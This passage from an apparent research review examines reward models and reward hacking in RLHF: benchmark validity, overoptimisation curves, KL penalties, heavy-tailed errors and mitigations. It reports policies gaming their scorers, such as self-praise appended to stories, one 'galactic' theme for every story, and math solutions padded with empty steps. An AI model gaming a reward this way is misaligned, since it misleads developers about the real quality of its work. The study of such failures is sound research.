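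These scores are limited in two ways. The mathematics domain has only 183 prompts, some of them on physics and chemistry. At that sample size, a score of 75% has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between models mean little. The focus domain includes requests for writing, but its bad responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they are off-topic or unresponsive. A score of 98% there shows that a reward model can recognize an irrelevant answer, but doesn't measure whether it can tell a good story from a dull one.

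Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from several base models and two collections of preference data. In mathematics, the choice of base model mattered far more than the choice of collection. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is strong at mathematics for its size, beat ones ten times larger built on Llama 3.1. This is better evidence that the base model's ability matters than Du and colleagues' correlation across eight language models, because Malik and colleagues controlled the preference data.

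More recently, *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested generative reward models of 7 billion parameters on several benchmarks. One was RM-Bench, a set of pairs of responses designed to test whether reward models notice subtle errors without being swayed by differences in style. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing earns 50% on both tests.

| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RM-Bench mathematics | RewardBench code | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety |
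|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reward training | 62.6 | 60.0 | 86.4 | 50.2 | 85.1 |
| RISE-Judge, from Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 59.8 | 89.7 | 55.9 | 90.7 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 | 63.3 | 89.4 | 52.5 | 91.2 |
| RM-R1, from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 90.6 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 56.5 | 84.3 |
| RM-OPD, from the same distillation | 95.8 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 92.0 |

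RISE-Judge shows the same pattern as RewardMATH. It ranks nearly every RewardBench mathematics pair correctly, but does no better than the untrained Qwen model on RM-Bench. The gap is as large for code, where all five models score above 86% on RewardBench and between 50% and 61% on RM-Bench. By contrast, the models that started from DeepSeek-R1's distillation, a language model trained to reason at length, do well on both sets of mathematics pairs. The distilled model scored 82.5% on RM-Bench mathematics before reward training.

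Su and colleagues trained RM-OPD only on mathematics, code and safety, so its results in other domains show how well that training transfers. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench it scored 61.0%, barely above the 59.4% of its base model and 30 points below its score in mathematics. On creative-writing pairs from another benchmark, RMB, it ranked 65.0% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A second model, which they trained on the same data by ordinary reinforcement learning, did slightly better, with 67.7%. RMB also tests whether a model can pick the best response from a group of at least three. RM-OPD did better on this task for creative writing, with 52.3% against the second model's 47.0%, where guessing would get at most a third.

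A 35% error rate means something different in creative writing than in mathematics, where a reward model that prefers a wrong answer is mistaken. RMB measures agreement with human or machine judgements of quality, and people often disagree about quality, as they did in the summarisation work. A reward model that disagrees with a label in creative writing may therefore have a defensible preference.

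### What these tests predict about training

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its results in best-of-n sampling fairly well. Malik and colleagues used a fixed policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven test sets, including GSM8K and MATH, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average accuracy of the responses it picked was 0.87. Scores in the mathematics domain were especially good predictors for GSM8K, MATH and a set of coding problems. However, the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, so the high correlation does not guarantee that the benchmark can separate the best few.

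The results were different when Malik and colleagues trained with PPO. They used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy and measured the average score of each resulting policy on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Within that range, a difference of nearly 19 points in benchmark accuracy had little effect on the policy's performance.

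Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These were built on a different base model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though it descends from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO. The researchers found the same gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. Scores on other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-n results but poorly with PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

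These PPO results do not test whether benchmark accuracy predicts reward hacking. The reported result for each reward model comes from the best checkpoint across several training runs. If a policy improved at first and then began to exploit the reward model, the later decline would not appear in the results. The average over nine tasks could also hide a drop in mathematics if scores on other tasks rose.

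In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores, in contrast to those of the existing benchmark, correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies and give an effective estimate of overoptimisation. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with the simpler expectation that accuracy on reasoning pairs matters. Of their four reward models, the two with the best RewardBench reasoning scores also gave the most accurate policies on reasoning tasks. But four reward models are too few to establish a relationship, and all of these tests use responses collected in advance, so they cannot include the responses a policy will write only after training against the reward model has changed it.

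## How optimisation turns scoring errors into exploits

A reward model's accuracy on typical responses is a poor predictor of how well it works under optimisation, because optimisation selects the highest-scoring responses, and errors can be far more common among those than among responses in general.

### A rare error in best-of-n sampling

Suppose a policy solves a mathematical problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, and the reward model gives these solutions a mean score of 1. Another 38% of attempts are ordinary wrong solutions, with a mean score of 0. The remaining 2% are also wrong but contain a feature that the reward model overrates, such as a closing claim that the result was checked, and their mean score is 4. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

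A benchmark would compare random correct solutions with random wrong ones. The correct solution outscores an ordinary wrong one 76% of the time and an overrated one only 2% of the time. Since only one wrong solution in twenty is overrated, pairwise accuracy is about 72%. Without the feature, it would be 76%. A test with a couple of hundred problems could easily miss a difference that small.

In best-of-n sampling, the probability that the chosen solution is correct is

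n × 0.6 × ∫ φ(x − 1) F(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and F(x) is the share of all samples that score below x. For every score x, the integral counts the cases in which a correct solution has that score and the other n − 1 samples all score lower.

| n | Draws with an overrated sample | Average score of the chosen solution | Chosen solution correct | Correct if the 2% were ordinary wrong solutions | KL divergence |
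|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.68 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.93 | 76% | 81% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 28% | 2.99 | 69% | 91% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 87% | 4.44 | 23% | 96% | 3.62 |

Accuracy peaks at 77% when n is 5 and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. At n = 100, wrong solutions that the reward model overrates make up 76% of the choices, although they were rare to begin with. Ordinary wrong solutions make up less than 1%.

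The score is informative over most of its range. Of the solutions that score close to 2, 87% are correct, but fewer than 2% of those that score close to 5 are. To score that high, a correct solution has to be four standard deviations above the average for correct solutions, while an overrated solution has to be only one above the average for overrated solutions. As n increases, the chosen solution is more likely to come from this upper range.

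For best-of-n, the KL divergence in the last column has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This multiplies the probability of a response with score x by nF(x)^(n−1), where F(x) is the probability that a sampled response scores x or lower. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from about 6 at a thousand samples to about 10 at 60,000.

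### Overoptimisation curves

Real reward models produce the same rise and fall. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the curves would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

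With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The fitted constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and the fitted constant β sets how fast overoptimisation erodes the gain. This β is not the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

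The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL divergence of 16, which would take 24 million samples. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger proxies were more robust. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many fresh comparisons raised the gold reward, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward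 peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

for every point of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of each apparent gain is real. Noise therefore makes optimisation disappointing, but not harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar responses, for which the relationship between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. Their example is a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

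All of these experiments used a synthetic gold reward and a single environment, the general instructions on which OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. The curves show how well a small reward model imitates a larger one, so they leave out any difference between the larger model's scores and what people want. They also average over prompts, which could hide a drop in performance on mathematics.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style training, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit with similar error. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow a particular formula.

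### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. If σ is their standard deviation, K the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

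σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term limits how much any policy can gain by moving a given distance. The data term limits how much can be learned from the comparisons. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the largest of N normal values grows only as √(2 log N). Once the K term exceeds the data term, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each run used M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, on prompts that included mathematics and code. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.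 √log M rises by only 40% over the tested range of M.

The remaining symbol, p, is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, so pM is roughly the number of comparisons that bear on it. A large data set can still contain few comparisons that help with mathematics. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 13.3 if all of them are relevant and 8.7 if 1% are, so the sensible limit on the KL divergence would be correspondingly lower in the second case. This applies the model loosely, because the model uses the same p for every prompt and ignores features that responses share. Aouad and colleagues also did not measure correctness, since the gold reward on a mathematical prompt was still a preference model's score.

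### An early case in mathematics

In one of the first experiments with learned scores, selecting among too many solutions lowered mathematical accuracy, even though the scoring model was trained to judge correctness. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained an outcome reward model, which they called a verifier. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They trained the verifier to predict these labels, then used it for best-of-n sampling on the test problems.

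With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of samples increased to 400 (a KL divergence of about 5), then began to fall. The paper's explanation is that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The training and test problems came from the same collection, and the same model wrote the solutions for both, so selection alone produced hacking within the verifier's own domain.

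Selection was still very useful. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues normally stopped at 100 samples, which captured most of the benefit.

They also let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. Voting makes a single overrated solution less dangerous, since it can win only if others near the top reach the same wrong answer. It gives less protection when solutions that share an overrated feature also tend to make the same mistake.

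### Prompt shift and response shift

The input a reward model later receives can differ from its training data in two ways. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define prompt shift as a change in the distribution of prompts, and response shift as a change in the responses while the prompts stay the same. Using a chat reward model on mathematics causes prompt shift from the first training step. Response shift grows during training, as the policy's responses become less like the responses that people compared to create the reward model's training data.

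In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and tested it with the posts, the summaries or both translated into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the model's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

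| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Response shift reduced accuracy more than three times as much as prompt shift did. This comparison probably understates the effect of prompt shift between domains, because translation does not change what makes a response good.

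LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. Under light corruption, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Under heavy corruption, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on clean text. If training a policy changes responses in a similar way, the most misleading scores may come early in training, when responses are slightly unfamiliar but not yet strange. However, random word changes are a crude stand-in for the changes training makes, and LeVine and colleagues do not present them as realistic.

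On these fixed test pairs, the two shifts together lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. They compound during training, however, because prompt shift creates an error, such as too much credit for a paragraph that claims to check the result, and training then makes responses with that paragraph more common. In the best-of-n example, suppose a developer trains the policy to reproduce its best-of-4 choices exactly, then repeats the process with the new policy. Two rounds give the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original policy, and three rounds give the same distribution as best-of-64. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76% after the first round, then falls to 69% after the second and 36% after the third, even though each round selects from only four samples.

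Lin and colleagues trained a policy under both shifts at once. They trained reward models on one set of chat preferences, then used them in two rounds of DPO on different prompts, with responses from the policy as it changed. After initial DPO training, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. With an explicit reward model, it rose to 13.6% after the first round and 13.9% after the second. With an implicit one, it rose to 11.0% and then 11.1%. Gains nearly stopped in the second round. The reward model may have been becoming less useful, but the policy had only 2 billion parameters and may also have had little room to improve.

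Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models on chat, instructions and summaries, in five settings with some form of distribution shift. The implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the explicit models' advantage does not extend to mathematics.

### Why unlimited initial data does not remove response shift

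Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons before training cannot solve the problem completely, even with unlimited data.

Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences perfectly. The fitting procedure must therefore compromise, and it makes its smallest errors on the kinds of responses that are common in the data. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, it finds the best compromise for that policy. Once training has changed the policy, a different compromise would be better, but more comparisons of the old responses do not lead to it. The policy's updates then rely on the wrong reward model, so training may not reach the best policy however long it runs.

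For example, a reward model might only be able to fit a straight line between length and quality. If the starting policy writes short answers, and the longer ones among them are better, the line will slope upward. Training on a million more short answers will make the estimate of that slope more precise, but the line will still slope upward for answers so long that extra length makes them worse.

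The argument assumes that the reward model is imperfect. A reward model flexible enough to represent human preferences exactly could in principle learn them from unlimited data, because a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. In practice the data are finite, and many responses that a policy later produces will not closely resemble any in the data.

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model during training without collecting new labels. They weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce its two responses than the starting policy was:

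weight = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)]

Comparisons that resemble the policy's current output then count for more. In a summarisation experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after the new method with one refit, and 73.6% with two. On a short-answer chatbot task, the gains over PPO were only about 3 to 4 points.

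The weighting may not be responsible for most of this improvement, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each refit, the penalty pulls towards the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison, PPO alone reached 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method with one refit 68.6%. Because the raw weights vary widely, Ackermann and colleagues also raised them to the power 0.001, so two comparisons whose raw weights differ by a factor of e^100 end up with weights that differ by only about 10%. None of their tasks involved mathematics.

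Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses addresses response shift more directly. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model at each stage, the final gold reward should be βd log k higher than with one reward model throughout. This assumes that the constants stay the same between stages and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

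*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes another approach, adapting the reward model as the policy changes. It does this using the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. In the paper's example of overoptimisation, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Hacked and normal responses produced clearly different patterns in the policy's hidden states.

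Response shift does not always lead to hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps with a reward from a language model that judged whether answers were correct. The researchers checked the reward against known answers for all 25,600 samples in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to push the average reward above its accuracy. But the runs were short, and the reward estimated correctness rather than human preference.

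### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty improved gold reward no more than early stopping would have. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but the same gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The best-of-n example shows why a KL penalty can fail. The policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. On the three groups of solutions, its accuracy is 65% with β = 2, 53% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 0.5. No value of β does noticeably better than 65%, while best-of-5 reaches 77%. With β = 1 the KL divergence is 1.3, the same as for best-of-9, which still chooses a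 correct solution 75% of the time. The penalised policy does worse because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few highest scores, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking.

The KL divergence also stays small when the policy amplifies a behaviour that the starting policy already shows occasionally. A policy can go from including the overrated feature in 2% of its responses to including it in all of them at a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, measured on the 2024 AIME problems. The penalty discourages responses that the reference model would rarely produce, but it does not stop the policy from collapsing onto a few "shortcut" responses that the reference model does produce. A very strong penalty limits all changes to the policy, including useful ones.

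*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail even more completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true quality than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

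Suppose the probability of a score above t is t^−3. A policy that moves 1% of its output to responses scoring above 1,000 raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead moves one response in 100,000 above a score of a million, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. The policy can therefore produce normal responses almost all of the time and still raise its average score through rare responses that the reward model vastly overrates. If scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 would allow a gain of at most 0.55.

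Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. The scores of 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one was only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer ones could still score much higher.

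But light tails alone do not make a reward model safe. In the best-of-n example, all scores are normally distributed, yet accuracy collapses because the large errors occur only in wrong solutions, so they are not independent of quality. Correctness also has an upper limit, unlike the quality in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation, and conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

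Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range. In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues reshape the reward before training on it. Neither step corrects a ranking that puts wrong solutions above correct ones.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

A KL penalty restricts the policy's whole distribution. It is also possible to lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replace the reward r(x, y) with

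r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is a vector that the reward model computes internally for the response, and P is a small network's prediction of T. The network was trained on responses the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems. It predicts well only for similar responses, so the squared error between P and T measures how unfamiliar a response is. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also measure this.

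They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and a reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that collected chat conversations and preferences. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest percentage accuracy at any n up to 512, then the percentage accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
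|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The first column is direct evidence that a preference reward model can be exploited on reasoning tasks without further training of the policy. Accuracy fell, which would not have happened if the scores were merely uninformative.

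In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 solutions, the reward model gave the top rank to a long, numbered one that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. With the penalty, this solution dropped to 996th place.

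The penalty greatly reduced the decline, but much of the benefit came from relying less on the reward model, and the results do not show that the penalty repaired it. On GSM8K at n = 512, choosing the most familiar-looking response without using the reward was nearly as accurate as combining familiarity with the reward. On the other two test sets, adding the reward model made the choice worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its unreliability on harder problems.

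Formatting may also explain part of this. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, and the researchers think the penalty probably flagged the wrong laundry solution because it did not follow that format. The MATH-500 accuracies are also surprisingly low for a model of this kind, so some correct answers may have been counted as errors because they were in the wrong format.

Pessimism can penalise a response for being unusual even when it is unusually good. Its effect also depends on which responses the small network has learned to treat as normal. If the policy already makes a mistake regularly, solutions with that mistake will count as normal, so the penalty will barely change their scores.

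## What models do to raise the score

Policies have learned to raise their scores on writing tasks by adding praise of their own work and giving every story the same theme. In mathematics, they have learned to pad solutions with needless steps, plan without solving the problem, or write almost nothing. In every experiment below, the reward model scored the kind of text it was trained on, so these are cases of reward hacking without a change of domain.

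### Self-praise in creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write, mainly in Chinese. For one version, they used GRPO with an ordinary preference reward model, which they had trained on about 200,000 comparisons, 30,000 of them between pieces of writing. This version learned to end its responses with long explanations of how well its writing met the request.

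The version called Writing-Zero was trained with a generative reward model that compares two responses. The reward model writes criteria and a critique, then scores both responses from 0 to 10. For each prompt, training uses one of the policy's responses, picked at random, as a reference. Every response that beats the reference earns +1, and the others earn −1.

The table compares the two policies with a model that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on examples, without reinforcement learning. The last two columns show scores on the public benchmark WritingBench and on an in-house test.

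| Model | Response length | Length of redundant explanation | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Redundant explanation makes up 22% of the average response under the ordinary reward model, 10% for the fine-tuned model and 4% for Writing-Zero. The rest of the response is also 18% longer under the ordinary reward model than for Writing-Zero. The paper gives no unit for the lengths, which could be characters or tokens, but these percentages don't depend on the unit.

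The policy whose responses contained the most self-explanation had the highest WritingBench score of any model in the comparison, although Jia and colleagues found that some of its responses became gibberish early in training. The benchmark appears to share some of the reward model's errors. The in-house test also uses another reward model as the judge, but Jia and colleagues trained it on human judgements of responses to the test prompts and found that it agreed closely with people.

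The ordinary reward model correctly ranked 64.7% of fixed pairs of creative-writing responses, compared with 57.5% for the generative one, but training with it produced a worse policy. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts the results of PPO. However, Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so either change could explain the difference between the policies.

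The effect was weaker when training started from the fine-tuned model. In a human evaluation on 166 prompts, the policy trained with the generative reward model won 28 comparisons, tied 120 and lost 18 against the one trained with the ordinary reward model, a gap that chance could easily produce. The published examples are also mixed. When a prompt asked for a message to comfort a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model added an analysis of the metaphors and a note on the message's emotional intelligence, while the other policy wrote only the message. When a prompt asked for a farewell card to a cat of fifteen years, both policies added notes on the design of their cards.

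### One theme for every story

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, followed a policy as it learned to hack a reward model for stories. The reward model comes from LitBench, a collection of human preferences between stories written for prompts on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that its developers had already trained as an assistant. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of about 102,000.

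The researchers measured quality separately with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model judges 96 stories on 22 criteria to produce a score from 0 to 100. They also trained a second policy with penalties for exploits, adding the penalties as the exploits appeared.

| Reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model score, average over steps 150–200 |
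|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell by 4.1 points. With penalties, the benchmark score reached a higher peak and then fell by 1.6 points. The policy trained with penalties scored higher on the benchmark, but the reward model scored stories from the policy trained without them 1.26 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size between two stories on the same prompt means a 78% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one.

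By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model does not score the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, but the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts still rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits spread from the stories to the reasoning because the policy writes both in one continuous text.

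Writing about a galactic empire for every prompt is a fault even though each story may be good on its own, and a reward model that scores one story at a time cannot detect it. EQ-Bench also rates each story separately, so it may understate how much variety the policy lost.

The penalties work as follows. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent stories with their scores. It looks for a fault that the higher-scoring stories share, and it can add at most one new penalty to the list. A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list, and the training reward becomes

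reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalised faults in y)

In the creative-writing run, new exploits kept appearing until near the end. GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties during the run, and a penalty is dropped once none of the sampled stories triggers it. The first penalty, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself. Later ones covered fragments of garbled text (step 15), excessive length (step 25), stakes inflated to a cosmic scale (step 40), endings that keep restating the theme (step 50), villains who abandon their views after a short speech (step 95) and fake official documents in the middle of the story (step 175).

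The benchmark gain may be somewhat inflated, because GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark's judge. A policy that avoids the faults GLM 5.2 lists should score well when GLM 5.2 is the judge. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in a second task, clinical counselling, by using two other language models to judge the same conversations. The penalties helped according to both, but the researchers report no such check for the stories. The method also needs an extra model to check every response, and it can penalise an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it.

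In the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse reply showed one of the exploits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so pairs, and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on the new model also hacked it, mostly by exploiting different faults. The new model's test accuracy was almost the same as the original's (78.6% against 78.5%), so test accuracy did not reveal the old weaknesses or the new ones.

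### Padding in mathematics

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common hacks in reasoning tasks, including reasoning without solving the problem, writing too few or very short steps, meaningless repetition, and reaching a correct answer through wrong logic. Most of the detailed evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step. Because these models were trained on mathematics, a lack of mathematical training data cannot explain why policies hack them, and the experiments do not measure how much worse a reward model trained on stories would do on mathematics.

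Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy on MATH with PPO. The policy earned 1 for a correct final answer, plus a multiple of the sum of its step scores. It learned to write more and more steps, which shrank to single words or emoji, and it ended up less accurate than a policy rewarded only for correct answers.

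One example question asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15. The policy opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, without doing either. Much later, it wrote steps containing only the word "ready" (0.12) or "nothing" (0.13). The total reward reached 146.42, although a correct answer is worth only 1.

The process reward model scored the meaningless steps far below the others, but each one still raised the total because its score was positive. A hundred steps at 0.13 add 13 points before scaling. The reward model overrated the opening steps, but the endless padding came from the developers' decision to add up the step scores.

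Gao, Xu and colleagues confirmed this by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense steps at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, raised the total score far above the original's, even with a length penalty. They also tried an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution. It did not lead to padding, but its results were no better than those from checking the answer.

They propose two remedies. One, called Clip, replaces each step score r with

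min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.13 loses 0.77, so extra steps can never add to the total. A response with no steps also earns 0, the maximum, which leaves the reward for a correct answer as the only reason to attempt a solution. The other remedy, Delta, uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most of the scores cancel when added up. Both made training more stable.

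### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

A single wrong step can ruin a solution, so another option is to judge the solution by its lowest step score. Developers already did this when using process reward models for best-of-n sampling. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same rule in reinforcement learning and called their method PURE. If step w has the lowest score among n steps, the credit for step t is

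min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps before the worst one are also penalized for it, and later steps have no effect. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gives lower scores more weight.

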